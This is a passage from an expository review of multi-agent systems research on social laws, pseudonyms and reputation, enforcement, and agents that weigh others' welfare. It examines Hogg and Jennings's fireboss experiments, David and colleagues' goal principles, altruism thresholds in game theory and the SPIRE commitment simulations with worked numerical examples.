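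Finding a good law can be hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Implementing a law also takes resources, so Ågotnes (2012), in *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, treats the choice of law as an optimisation problem in which the designer weighs those resources against several goals.

The robots' guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the laws. Keeping to the right is in a robot's own interest once the others do it. Shoham and Tennenholtz also suggest a law that robots should return shared tools to their places, but a self-interested robot would save time by leaving a tool where it last used it.

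### Laws that agents have a reason to keep

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, asked which social laws agents with different designers would keep obeying. The agents in this theory judge each action by its worst possible result if the others obey the law. A law is stable if all the actions it allows guarantee an agent the same payoff and no forbidden action guarantees more.

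In the prisoner's dilemma, a law that requires cooperation is unstable because, if the other agent obeys, an agent gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. A law that requires defection is stable, since an agent that cooperated alone would get 0 instead of 1, but nobody would want that law. A large enough fine for defecting would make the cooperative law stable.

Sometimes a law is stable because it leaves agents some freedom. Tennenholtz describes two agents that can each invest in one of four ways, A, B, C or D. Both agents face the payoffs below, which fit the description.

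| Agent's choice | Payoff if the other chooses A | Payoff if the other chooses B | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that whenever either of two agents chooses C or D, at least one of them gets 0, so the designer wants to exclude both options. A law that assigns each agent a single action is unstable, because if one has to choose A, the other gains by switching to D, and if one has to choose B, the other gains by switching to C. But a law that allows both A and B is stable, because neither agent knows which the other will pick, so switching to C or D risks a payoff of 0.

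The stability depends on the agents' caution as well as their uncertainty. If an agent maximises its expected payoff and thinks the other will choose A 60% of the time, it expects 1.2 from D and only 1 from obeying, so it disobeys. Tennenholtz argues that worst-case reasoning suits agents under contract to achieve a certain number of goals, because delivering what they promised matters more to them than a good average. To keep other agents obeying, the penalty for guessing wrong would have to be larger.

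Some situations have no stable law. In Tennenholtz's example, two agents have two actions each. One always wants to match the other's choice, the other always wants to differ, and neither agent values any two outcomes equally. Whatever the law allows, one agent prefers something else.

### New names for old offenders

Reciprocity and fines both depend on knowing who did what. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied a large group whose members meet a random partner each round and can look up what every name has done. Each partner gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. With permanent names, a simple rule sustains cooperation: defect against anyone who broke the rule in the last round, and otherwise cooperate. Compared with mutual cooperation, an offender gains 1 by defecting but loses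 2 in the next round, when it must cooperate while its partner defects.

If agents can change names freely, one that defects can return as a newcomer. The group could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then a single mistake or malicious agent would end cooperation for everyone. A more robust arrangement requires newcomers to cooperate even though established members sometimes defect against them. An agent that starts over under a new name then loses more than it gained by defecting.

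These dues apply to honest newcomers too. If newcomers replace a fraction α of the group each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α). The loss is 0.5% when they replace 1% of the group each round, and 11% when they replace 20%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium gives a noticeably higher average payoff when the group is large and members occasionally make mistakes.

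Sen's agents would be especially vulnerable. An exploiter whose chance of getting help again had fallen to 0.5% could return to 21% by changing its name. According to *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, tit-for-tat is unstable against such exploiters unless new identities cost enough. In an experiment with people, Kamei found that groups failed to cooperate when members could hide their identities for free. When they had to pay to hide, almost everyone revealed their identity and cooperated.

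An entry fee serves the same purpose as dues without the defections, but Friedman and Resnick point out that owners differ in wealth. The best single fee may keep poor owners out and still fail to deter the richest from misbehaving. Members could instead post a bond and forfeit it if they misbehave, but then some authority has to judge their behaviour.

Friedman and Resnick preferred that an intermediary issue each person one permanent name per community. The intermediary can do this without learning the name, using a cryptographic version of signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. This restores nearly full cooperation, though someone has to run the service and check who is applying. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) still lists fake identities as a basic threat to open networks of AI agents, and reports that existing work has not fully solved how to tie an agent's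 code to a responsible user.

### Large groups and missing information

Agents can also defect without being punished because they seldom meet the same partner twice. Earlier work by the economists Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed that even anonymous strangers can cooperate if anyone who sees a defection starts defecting against everybody. Defection then spreads through the group, so the agent who started it loses more than it gains.

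Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that cooperation through repeated dealings breaks down in large groups if some members always defect and nobody knows exactly how many. An agent that joins the defectors makes the group look as if it had contained one more of them from the start. When a very large group has 100 of these defectors on average, the change is almost undetectable, at about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every agent can therefore defect at almost no risk.

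Cooperation can fail even when agents can recognise one another. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that it fails when the group is large compared with the square of the number of rounds its members expect to play. If members expect to play 100 rounds, that means groups of well over 10,000. Splitting into smaller groups can restore cooperation, but members then lose the chance to trade with outsiders.

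The type of sanction also matters. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022), the same two economists found that when some members of a large population never contribute, rewarding contributors can't sustain voluntary public goods, but penalizing those who don't contribute can.

Agents who are supposed to respond to a defection also have to learn of it. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) considers agents who can observe and talk to only their neighbours. The folk theorem then holds exactly when the network stays connected after any one agent is removed. Otherwise, a single agent can stand between two parts of the network and control what each learns about the other.

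Responsibility is harder to trace when one program advises many people. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses language models whose advice can be judged only by what their clients do. It proves that patient models can still sustain cooperation, using strategies designed to identify which model caused a deviation.

### Who pays for enforcement?

Under Friedman and Resnick's rule for permanent names, a punisher gains, getting 2 instead of 1, whereas under grim trigger the punisher loses along with the offender. When punishing leaves the punisher worse off, a self-interested agent would rather leave it to others. Tewolde and colleagues call agents that do so second-order free riders. These include agents that always cooperate, because they do their share of the work but let defectors go unpunished.

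To discourage this, agents must be able to tell a defection that punished an offender from one that exploited an innocent partner, so they need to know whom the defector was facing and what that partner had done before. In principle, this extra information makes cooperation easier to sustain, but it didn't help in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, who told six language models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. With a fixed partner, the models achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation. With changing partners, they achieved 32% when they saw a record of each partner's recent actions, and 23% when the record also included the extra information. With enforceable contracts and side payments, they achieved 80%.

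Agents can also learn a reputation system themselves. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten learning agents could help one another by giving up some of their own payoff. They learned a rule that lowers an agent's reputation by about one point when it receives help and raises it by about the same amount when it is refused. As with Sen's balances, an agent that has just received a favour is less likely to get another, so the agents take turns. An agent that broke this pattern would lower its own total payoff.

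None of this helps when the beneficiaries are strangers who can never repay the favour. Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, simulated a road on which cars sometimes drop mattresses. Driving round a mattress takes 5 time steps and moving it takes 10, but moving it saves time for the cars behind. Some drivers stopped to move mattresses if they had time to spare, and nobody punished the rest. Average journey times fell sharply once more than 20% of drivers helped, but hardly changed further above 50%.

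Mohamed and Huhns argue that helpers benefit in the long run from belonging to a society that does well. But drivers who don't help enjoy the same clear road and save 5 steps at every mattress, so a self-interested driver would leave the mattresses for someone else to move.

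## What happens when agents are built to weigh others' welfare?

In Mohamed and Huhns's simulation, a driver that stops to move a mattress off the road loses time, but the traffic as a whole gains if at least two more cars are coming. A driver that weighed the others' savings against its own loss would stop, even if nobody could fine it, pay it or return the favour. Castelfranchi told the 1997 panel that designers could build such motives into agents instead of relying on outside incentives. A rule for doing so was published the same year.

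### A rule for responsible agents

Jennings and Campos (1997), in *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents*, wanted agents that keep control of their own decisions but also share resources with a larger community. Their principle of social rationality allows a member of a responsible society to take an action whose joint benefit is greater than its joint loss. David, Sichman and Coelho, who criticised the principle, explain in *On being responsible* (1999) that joint benefit combines the agent's gain with the overall system's gain.

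The rule works well for the ten jobs and two servers discussed earlier. It allows a fifth job to move to the second server but not a sixth, because the sixth would delay the others by more than it saved itself. If nine jobs are on the second server, their owners may move jobs back until five are left, which gives the lowest possible total.

However, the rule only permits an agent to take such an action. Under Newell's principle, an agent will select an action that leads to one of its goals, but an owner who leaves the ninth job where it is hasn't broken Jennings and Campos's rule. The rule also gives no preference for an action with a net benefit of 10 over one with a net benefit of 1. A designer can fill both gaps by making the agent take the action with the highest net joint benefit.

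This kind of responsibility is different from benevolence. Suppose an agent in a warehouse gets two requests for help, each of which would take it 6 minutes. The first would save the asker 10 minutes, and the second would save 3. A benevolent agent accepts both, and the group saves 1 minute. A selfish agent refuses both, and the group saves nothing. An agent that weighs the joint benefit accepts only the first request, and the group saves 4 minutes.

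Susanne Kalenka and Jennings did test such agents in a warehouse. They had first surveyed the attitudes agents can take towards one another, and asked how those attitudes lead to systems with very different properties, in *On Social Attitudes* (1995). In *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents* (1999), they proposed their own socially responsible decision rule and tried it on a group of agents that unload lorries. They reported that the rule let both the individual agent and the overall system perform well, as Jennings and Campos had reported for their agents.

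Hogg and Jennings, in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, found two gaps in the warehouse framework. The framework left out the practical effects of limited resources, and it gave no guidance to an agent that belongs to several groups or coalitions at once. (This is Lisa Hogg, not the Hogg who wrote about computational ecosystems.) A later framework, in Kalenka and Jennings's *Distinguishing social agent behaviour* (2002), partly fills the second gap because its agents can reason separately about benefits to themselves, to particular subgroups and to the whole system.

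### The weighted formula

Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, turned the principle into something an agent can calculate. The agent gives each action a the value

W(a) = s × u(a) + t × (û₁(a) + û₂(a) + … + ûₙ(a))

and takes the action with the highest value. Here u(a) is the agent's own payoff, the terms with hats are its estimates of the other agents' payoffs, and s and t are weights. W is therefore the agent's utility, in the sense of the first section. If t is zero, the agent is self-interested. If s and t are equal, it maximises the group's total payoff.

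An agent with equal weights gives its own payoff the same weight as each other agent's, because the second weight applies to the sum of the others' payoffs, not their average. In a group of six, its own payoff gets one sixth of the total weight and the other five agents' payoffs get the rest.

A more general version gives every other agent its own weight, so an agent can ignore some of the others or favour its friends. Hogg and Jennings also mention envious agents, which Brainov had earlier defined as considering others in a negative sense. A negative t would produce such agents.

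A decision theorist could combine all of this in one utility function without mentioning weights. Hogg and Jennings objected that such a function hides how and why the agent reasons, which designers need to know when they build complex systems. Keeping the parts separate also lets an agent that is short of time leave some of the other agents out of the sum.

In one example, three agents, A, B and C, each look after part of a park, each with two bulldozers for fighting fires. When a fire breaks out in A's area, A can fight it alone or ask B or C for a bulldozer. Asking takes time, and the other agent may refuse. Suppose A expects to lose 40 acres if it fights alone, 20 if C lends a bulldozer, and 46 if C refuses, because the fire spreads while A waits. Lending would add 10 acres to C's own expected losses. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that C will agree, asking reduces A's expected losses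 by 14.8 acres and increases C's by 8.

Once A has asked, C has to compare its own 10 acres with the 26 that A loses if C refuses. The table shows what A and C each do when they have the same weights, for the five pairs of weights that Hogg and Jennings used in their experiments.

| Type of agent | Own weight : others' weight | Value to A of asking | Value to C of lending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
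| Selfish | 1 : 0 | +14.8 | −10 | A asks, C refuses |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 : 0.25 | +9.1 | −1 | A asks, C refuses |
| Balanced | 0.5 : 0.5 | +3.4 | +8 | A asks, C lends |
| Social tendency | 0.25 : 0.75 | −2.3 | +17 | A doesn't ask |
| Selfless | 0 : 1 | −8 | +26 | A doesn't ask |

Only the balanced agents complete the loan, which reduces the two agents' combined losses by 10 acres. The two selfish types waste time on a request that fails, while the two most generous types would agree to lend but are too considerate to ask. If C had lost only 2 acres by lending, the selfish-tendency and social-tendency agents would also have completed the loan.

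### The debt to Harsanyi

Hogg and Jennings took the weighted sum from the economist John Harsanyi, who derived it from two assumptions. The first is that each member's preferences, and the preferences we use to judge on the group's behalf, meet the usual conditions for rational choice under risk. The second is that if every member is indifferent between two options, we judge them equally good for the group. Together, these assumptions imply that we must rank options for the group by a weighted sum of the members' payoffs.

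To see why, suppose one outcome gives two agents 9 and 1, another gives them 1 and 9, and a third gives them 5 each. A fair coin toss between the first two is worth 5 on average to each agent, so both are indifferent between the toss and the third outcome. The group's judgement must therefore rank the toss and the third outcome equally. An unweighted sum does this, because every outcome totals 10. The egalitarian measure does not, because it values each of the first two outcomes, and so a toss between them, at 1, but the third at 5.

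Anyone who prefers each agent getting 5 to a coin toss that will leave one agent with 1 may see this as a reason to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Hogg and Jennings conceded that social welfare functions of this type don't preserve equity.

The theorem is a good reason to use a weighted sum, but it doesn't determine the weights, so it gives no reason to prefer weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to equal ones. One can choose the weights sensibly only if the agents' payoffs are on a common scale. Hogg and Jennings assumed that they were, which is reasonable when every payoff is measured in burnt land. They also kept Harsanyi's distinction between what is best for an individual and what that individual thinks is best for society. However, Harsanyi intended the weighted sum as a moral judgement, while their agents can use it to favour themselves as much as they like.

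The formula also requires every agent to estimate what each action is worth to all the others. Hogg and Jennings thought this was feasible for tens of agents, but that it would take too much computation in most cases for hundreds or thousands.

### Six firebosses

They tested the formula in Phoenix, an existing simulation of fires in a park. Six agents, called firebosses, each looked after one region and controlled one, two or three bulldozers, which they could lend to one another. No fire needed more than three bulldozers. A fireboss's payoff depended on how much land burned in its region, and the group's result was the total land burned in the park.

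To choose an action, a fireboss projected how its fire would spread with and without an extra bulldozer. It also estimated how likely the others were to have fires of their own and to agree to a loan. Each run had two to six fires, with random times, places, sizes and weather, and Hogg and Jennings averaged the results over 12 runs. They also tried slow, medium and fast decision-making, and found that less time to think had much the same effect as fewer bulldozers.

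In the first experiments, all six firebosses had the same weights. Balanced agents lost the least land in total. Social-tendency agents generally did well too, and selfless agents did worse than either. The two selfish types lost the most, and their results worsened fastest as bulldozers became scarce. The differences were smaller when every agent had three bulldozers, because loans mattered less.

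Hogg and Jennings's explanations mostly match the table above. The selfish agents wasted time on requests that the others were bound to refuse. The selfless agents missed chances to borrow idle bulldozers, but they kept fighting their fires.

The scoring favoured the balanced agents, though. Each chose whatever it expected to save the most land across the park, and Hogg and Jennings ranked the groups by how much land they saved there. With perfect estimates and instant decisions, no other weights could have led a fireboss to a better choice by that measure, given what the other five were doing. The balanced agents could still have lost, because their estimates were rough and their calculations took time. The experiment tested whether those problems would cancel their advantage, and with six agents they didn't.

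The agents' good individual results add no evidence beyond the group's total loss, which is the sum of the losses in six regions. The average fireboss loses exactly a sixth of that total, so when all the agents in a group are the same, the weights that are best for the group are also best for its average member.

This makes one finding puzzling. Hogg and Jennings were surprised to find that social-tendency agents did very badly individually when bulldozers were scarce, although groups of them generally did well. These results can't both be true of the average agent in the same conditions. The individual results came from a single sample agent, which may explain part of the discrepancy. If the runs averaged four fires each and the fires were evenly spread, that agent had only about eight fires for each combination of weights and bulldozers, so a few bad ones could have changed its results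 a lot. It's also possible that these groups did well in total only when they had more bulldozers.

According to Hogg and Jennings, scarcity made an extra bulldozer so valuable that it outweighed the agents' concern for others. The agents therefore asked for loans, and the fires spread while their neighbours refused because they would lose too much by lending. But an agent with these weights values an acre of someone else's land as much as three of its own, so it should be slower to ask and quicker to lend than a balanced agent. Something other than the weights must have caused the refusals, perhaps poor estimates of what the others stood to lose. The experiment is therefore weak support for the theoretical reasons, discussed in the next section, why partial concern for others can backfire.

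### How selfish were the selfish agents?

The selfish agents also had a handicap that self-interest doesn't explain, which is that they kept asking for loans. In the example with A and C, a selfish A should ask only if the chance of a loan is at least 23%, because a refusal leaves it 6 acres worse off than fighting alone. When every agent is selfish, that chance is zero, and a rational egoist would notice this after a few refusals and stop asking.

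Hogg and Jennings's agents all started with the same estimate of how likely a request was to succeed, and were supposed to update it after each reply. But Hogg and Jennings report that the agents followed the same strategy whatever replies they received, and repeatedly asked firebosses that were never going to agree. Poor learning, rather than selfish motives, therefore accounted for some of the land that selfish groups lost.

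The rest of the loss can fairly be blamed on self-interest. Even if the selfish firebosses had stopped asking for help, they would leave a spare bulldozer idle in one region while the next one burned. Bargaining or reciprocity could reduce this kind of loss. C would lend its bulldozer for anything worth more than 10 acres, and A would give up to 20 to borrow it, so a side payment or a promise of future help could make both better off. The selfish firebosses could make neither kind of deal because Hogg and Jennings had programmed them never to lend. The experiment therefore compared concern for others with an unusually crude form of selfishness, and it doesn't show how much of the difference would remain against a cleverer one.

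### Mixed groups

Hogg and Jennings next made 25%, 50% or 75% of the agents selfish and gave the rest either balanced or selfless weights. (With six agents, 25% presumably meant one or two selfish ones.) These results are more informative because, in a mixed group, what is good for the group may not be good for each type of agent.

Both balanced and selfless agents lost more land as the number of selfish agents rose, but the selfless agents' losses grew much faster. Selfless agents gave away their bulldozers whenever asked, while balanced agents kept theirs when they had more to lose than the asker had to gain.

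The total results had the same pattern, except that adding a few selfish agents to a selfless group reduced the total loss. In a purely selfless group, many agents were willing to lend bulldozers but few asked for them. The selfish agents asked, so idle bulldozers went to regions with fires. As more of the group became selfish, fewer agents were willing to lend and the total loss rose again. Selfless agents could get the same benefit without any selfish ones if they were given enough concern for themselves to ask for help.

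In *Effects of different interaction attitudes on a multi-agent system performance* (1996), Cesta, Miceli and Rizzo compared solitary, parasite, selfish and social agents, which differed in how much they relied on themselves and whether they gave help. Hogg and Jennings describe these earlier results as consistent with their own, in that exploiters made the system perform worse and did more damage when resources were scarce.

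Hogg and Jennings call the balanced agents robust against exploitation, which is true compared with selfless ones. But the formula doesn't account for the asker's past behavior. A balanced C lends its bulldozer to a selfish A, which will never lend one back, for the same reason it would lend to a balanced A, because 26 acres are more than 10. Sen's reciprocating agents would record the loan and eventually stop helping. The only limit on balanced agents' generosity is that they must expect a loan to benefit the group overall.

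That is the right limit for a designer responsible for the whole park, to whom it doesn't matter which region burns. Refusing a useful loan to punish a selfish fireboss would only add to the damage. If each region had a separate owner, it would be the wrong limit, because A's selfishness would then harm C's owner.

### Changing the weights and learning whom to ask

Fixed weights can't suit every situation. An agent facing a small fire has time to work out what a loan would mean for all five neighbours, but one facing a large fire may do better to start digging. Hogg and Jennings therefore added a control layer that sets the weights, which agents to ask and whose payoffs to include in the sum. It bases these settings on the number of bulldozers, the wind, the seriousness of each fire (low, medium or high risk) and which firebosses have already turned down a request for the same fire.

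Firebosses with this layer lost less land than balanced or selfish ones, both individually and in total, whether they had one, two or three bulldozers. In some conditions the individual improvement was almost 50%. Hogg and Jennings credit the weights, a shorter calculation that saved time, and a change that stopped agents from asking the same neighbour twice about one fire. They didn't test these changes separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the weights.

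Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström also tested agents that become more willing to help if they complete more tasks than a set threshold, and less willing if they complete fewer. The agents completed more tasks when they were willing to help, but only if the need for help was low. The same limit may apply to the firebosses, who can help each other only while some of them have no fires of their own.

In a final set of experiments, Hogg and Jennings let the firebosses learn from replies. Each fireboss kept a score for every other and revised it after each request, according to how much land the request would save. A learning rate determined how strongly the latest reply affected the score. The firebosses usually asked neighbours with high scores, but sometimes tried others in case they had become more helpful or had not yet had a chance to show they were helpful.

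The learning agents lost even less land than those with the control layer alone. Faster learning was better, especially when each fireboss had only one bulldozer and had no time to waste on a refusal. Too much experimenting was harmful, partly because some of the neighbours an agent tried were far away, and the fire grew while their bulldozers travelled.

Hogg and Jennings also put learning agents into groups with selfish ones. Groups of only learning agents did best. When half the group was selfish, a learning agent had to experiment enough to find the neighbours that would help. A single learning agent among selfish ones did much worse, and faster learning helped it only slightly, since it could only learn to stop asking for help.

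That last case comes close to the missing comparison with a rational egoist. Any agent can use knowledge of which neighbours refuse to lend, and a selfish fireboss with the same scores would also have stopped wasting its time. Hogg and Jennings gave the ability to learn only to agents that already had social weights. To find out how much the weights themselves contribute, one would have to give selfish and social agents the same ability to learn and compare them.

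### Goals instead of utilities

David and colleagues agreed with Jennings and Campos that designers need a way to describe the social side of agents at a level above Newell's level of knowledge and goals. But they thought a principle at that higher level should be about goals rather than benefits and losses. Newell's level leaves out how an agent computes, and weighing a joint benefit against a joint loss is a computation, so they thought it belonged at a lower level.

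They had four more specific complaints:

- An agent can perform well by achieving its goals, whatever its utility.
- Maximising utility takes a lot of computing power. An agent with too little of it may be unable to follow the principle, though it could still follow Newell's.
- The principle builds in one permanent goal, joint utility, which an agent can't set aside when another goal matters more.
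- Joint utility alone can't explain why agents form organisations, and an agent that adopts another's goal can't assume that the other is maximising utility.

As an example of the third complaint, they describe large companies that buy a newspaper at a loss in order to gain prestige.

David and colleagues offered five principles instead, each of which gives an agent permission to do something:

1. It may take an action that it knows will lead to one of its own goals.
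2. If it depends on another agent for one of its goals, it may adopt a goal of that agent's.
3. It may take an action that will achieve one of its goals according to another agent, even if it doesn't know this itself.
4. If it knows that one of its actions will achieve another agent's goal, it may adopt that goal.
5. It may do something simply because another agent wants it to.

A responsible agent follows as many of these as its resources allow. A busy agent might follow only the first three, which all serve its own goals, and add the others when it has time. An agent that follows only the fifth is a slave. A helpful bidder in the Contract Net takes on another agent's task because it is able to do it, so it follows the first and fourth.

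The complaint about computing power is a good one. In Hogg and Jennings's fire-fighting experiments, agents did better when they left some of their neighbours out of the calculation. Goals are also often easier to discover than payoffs. C can see that A wants its fire put out long before it can estimate how many acres a bulldozer would save.

The newspaper example is weaker because it shows only that companies care about things other than money, and a utility function can include prestige as easily as profit. Conte's point that some goals are not interchangeable would have been stronger, because it applies to any single scale of value. The objection about computation fits Hogg and Jennings's formula better than the original principle, which doesn't specify how an agent should work out benefits and losses. David and colleagues themselves allow an agent to maximise utility at a lower level,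 once it has adopted its goals.

The biggest difficulty is that David and colleagues assumed, as a first step, that agents' goals don't conflict, and left conflicts for further principles. But the principle of social rationality was meant to deal with conflict. When A asks for a bulldozer, the first principle allows C to keep it for its own region and the fourth allows C to send it, and the list includes no rule for choosing between them. David and colleagues suggest that an agent can more easily look for an action that serves many other agents' goals than for one that maximises their utility. That would work for goals of similar importance. But suppose lending the bulldozer would save 100 acres in one region and lose 1 acre in each of two others. The loan would help one goal and harm two, so an agent that counted goals would keep the bulldozer and let the 100 acres burn.

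## How much concern for others is best?

In the fire-fighting experiments, groups did best when each agent gave the other agents' losses the same weight as its own. As agents move from selfishness towards equal weights, the group sometimes improves steadily, but a little concern can also change nothing or leave the group worse off than if its agents were selfish.

### Weights in the prisoner's dilemma

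Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section maximises w times its own payoff plus (1 − w) times its partner's. A selfish agent has w = 1, and an agent that maximises the total payoff has w = 0.5.

If an agent's partner cooperates, the agent gets a utility of 3 from cooperating and 5w from defecting, so it cooperates when w is below 0.6. If its partner defects, it gets 5(1 − w) from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates when w is below 0.8.

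| Weight on own payoff | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Total payoff at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 6 |
| Between 0.6 and 0.8 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 if only one cooperates, less or more if both choose at random |
| Above 0.8 | Defect | Defect | 2 |

An agent can therefore weight its own payoff almost 1.5 times as heavily as its partner's and still always cooperate. A weight of 0.9, however, has no effect.

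The two thresholds differ because an agent that cooperates with a cooperator lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 3, while cooperating with a defector lowers its own by only 1 and raises its partner's by 4. In the middle range, each agent's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. These agents therefore lack the dominant choice that selfish agents had and face a coordination problem. If they have no way to settle who cooperates, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has both choosing at random.

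When w = 0.75 and the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q + 1.25(1 − q) and defecting is worth 3.75q + (1 − q). These are equal when q is 1/4, so each agent cooperates a quarter of the time. Both cooperate with probability 1/16, exactly one does with probability 6/16, and neither does with probability 9/16. The expected total is (6 + 30 + 18)/16 = 3.375 out of a possible 6.

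That is still better than the 2 that selfish agents get. In this game the chance of cooperating is 4 − 5w throughout the middle range, so more concern steadily raises the total. But an individual agent can lose. If the pair settles on only one of them cooperating, that agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get among selfish agents. It accepts this because its partner gets 5.

Equal weights don't always remove the coordination problem. If a lone defector gets 7 instead of 5, two agents that both want the highest total have to work out which of them should defect. If they chose at random, each would cooperate five times in six, giving an expected total of about 6.2 instead of 7.

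Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, use this kind of threshold to measure how hard it is to get agents to cooperate. Their agents are self-interested but sign a contract to keep a share s of their rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share they can keep while cooperation remains dominant (strictly, the limit of such shares). It is 0.6 for the prisoner's dilemma used here. In their own version, cooperating always costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3, so the level is 3/4 and there is no middle range.

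The arithmetic is the same as for weights, but the contract transfers real payoffs between agents. With s at 0.6, a lone cooperator would receive 2 from its partner instead of ending up with nothing. The scheme therefore suits agents with separate owners, provided that payoffs can be transferred and something enforces the contract.

In larger groups it also matters whom each agent shares with. Willis and colleagues describe three agents in a ring, each of which can give up 1 to provide 3 to the next. If they share equally with everyone, they can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards. If each shares only with the agent whose action benefits it, they can keep up to 3/4.

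### When a little concern lowers the total

In the prisoner's dilemma, partial concern for others never brings total welfare below what selfish agents get, but in other games it can. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), an essay in *Economics and Philosophy*, uses a simple game-theoretic model to challenge the utilitarian idea that welfare improves when agents care about others as well as themselves. It argues that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish agents don't have, as in the middle range above. It also argues that when agents care somewhat about others but more about themselves, total welfare may be lower than with selfish agents even if there is no coordination problem.

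The second objection is more surprising, and a small example shows how it can hold. One agent owns a fast machine and decides whether to share it overnight. A second agent, the user, must prepare either a light or a heavy job before knowing whether it will have access. The heavy job hardly runs on the user's own machine. The owner's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | User prepares a light job | User prepares a heavy job |
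|---|---|---|
| **Owner locks the machine** | 20, 60 | 20, 10 |
| **Owner shares the machine** | 19, 64 | 5, 70 |

A selfish owner locks the machine whatever the user does. The user therefore prepares a light job, and the total is 80.

Now suppose both agents put a weight of 0.75 on their own payoff and 0.25 on the other's. If the job is light, the owner loses 1 by sharing and the user gains 4. If the job is heavy, the owner loses 15 and the user gains 60. In both cases a quarter of the user's gain is more than three-quarters of the owner's loss, so the owner shares. The user then gains 6 by choosing the heavy job over the light one, and the owner loses 14. Three-quarters of 6 is more than a quarter of 14, so the user chooses the heavy job, and the total falls to 75.

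When the weight is above 0.8, the owner locks the machine and the total is 80. Between 0.7 and 0.8, the owner shares the machine but the user does not hold back, and the total is 75. Below 0.7, the user also holds back, and the total is 83, the highest possible.

This can happen without a coordination problem only if the agents favour themselves. If they all maximise the total, the best outcome is always an equilibrium, because no agent can improve on it alone. The only danger is that they settle on a different equilibrium. The loss also depends on how agents respond to each other. If the others' actions stay the same, an agent that still favours itself gives something up only when the others gain more than it loses, so the total can't fall. In the example, the owner's generosity raises the total from 80 to 83, but the user's response lowers it to 75.

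The outcome also depends on timing. If the user could see the owner's decision before preparing a job, the owner would foresee the heavy job and lock the machine. If the agents could make a binding agreement, they could agree that the owner will share the machine and the user will prepare a light job. The argument is a good reason not to assume that more concern is always better, but it doesn't show how often partial concern does harm.

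The results in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) are also mixed. Each agent minimises (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the cost to society, where α measures its altruism. If the cost to society is the sum of all agents' costs, this is the same as adding α times the others' costs to its own. More altruism raises the worst-case price of anarchy in congestion games with linear delays and in games where agents split the cost of shared facilities, but makes no difference to it in valid utility games.

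However, when each agent picks a single resource and all have the same options, a bound on the price of anarchy falls as altruism increases. The example of ten jobs and two servers meets these conditions. If the owners count each minute of other people's delay as half a minute of their own, six or seven jobs end up on the second server. The total delay is then 76 or 79 minutes, compared with 91 or 100 for selfish owners and a possible minimum of 75.

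Altruism probably does badly in some more complicated networks because an altruistic agent also counts the delay it would cause others on a new route. That can keep it from leaving a poor arrangement when several agents would have to move together to improve it. These bounds apply to the worst equilibrium of the worst network, so they don't imply that altruism usually slows traffic.

### Keeping commitments in SPIRE

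In *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, Glass and Grosz (2003) tested how much social concern is best for members of a team who get better offers elsewhere. Their simulation, SPIRE, was modelled on a group that looks after a computer network by making backups, checking security and maintaining printers. An agent that has agreed to do one of these jobs may be offered outside work for the same time, such as a paid web search, and has to default on its team task to accept.

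The main experiments used these settings:

- The team had 12 agents and worked for 52 weeks. The results leave out the first 10.
- Each week had 40 time slots with 10 tasks in each. Tasks were worth between 5 and 100.
- There were 250 to 350 outside offers a week, which paid more on average than the team's tasks.
- Each agent received 10 tasks a week according to its record, with the most valuable going to agents that had defaulted least. The scheduler assigned the rest at random.

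When an agent defaults on a task, an idle colleague takes it over if one is available. Otherwise, the task goes undone. The team's members share the cost equally in both cases, but it is higher when nobody can take over.

A self-interested agent already has some reason to be reliable, since if it defaults, it bears a twelfth of the group's penalty and loses some valuable tasks in later weeks. Glass and Grosz added a private motive they called brownie points. An agent that turns down an offer gains points equal to the offer's value divided by the task's value. One that defaults loses points equal to the square of the task's value divided by the offer's value. The points are invisible to other agents and don't affect which tasks the agent gets.

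For example, suppose an agent with 100 points has committed to a task worth 40 and receives an offer worth 80. It would have 102 points if it kept its commitment and 80 if it defaulted. It expects to earn 270 in total, now and later, if it keeps its commitment and 300 if it defaults. SPIRE divides each number by the larger of its pair, so keeping the commitment scores 0.9 for income and 1 for points, and defaulting scores 1 for income and 0.78 for points. If income has a weight of 0.7 and points 0.3, the agent narrowly prefers to default. With equal weights, it keeps its commitment.

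The more weight agents put on brownie points, the less often they defaulted and the more the team earned from its own tasks after penalties. But total income, which includes outside work, peaked at a weight of 0.3 and then fell, although the results for nearby weights were too similar to tell apart. Since all the agents were alike, the average member's income peaked at the same weight. Agents with very high weights had refused outside offers worth more than the harm to the team.

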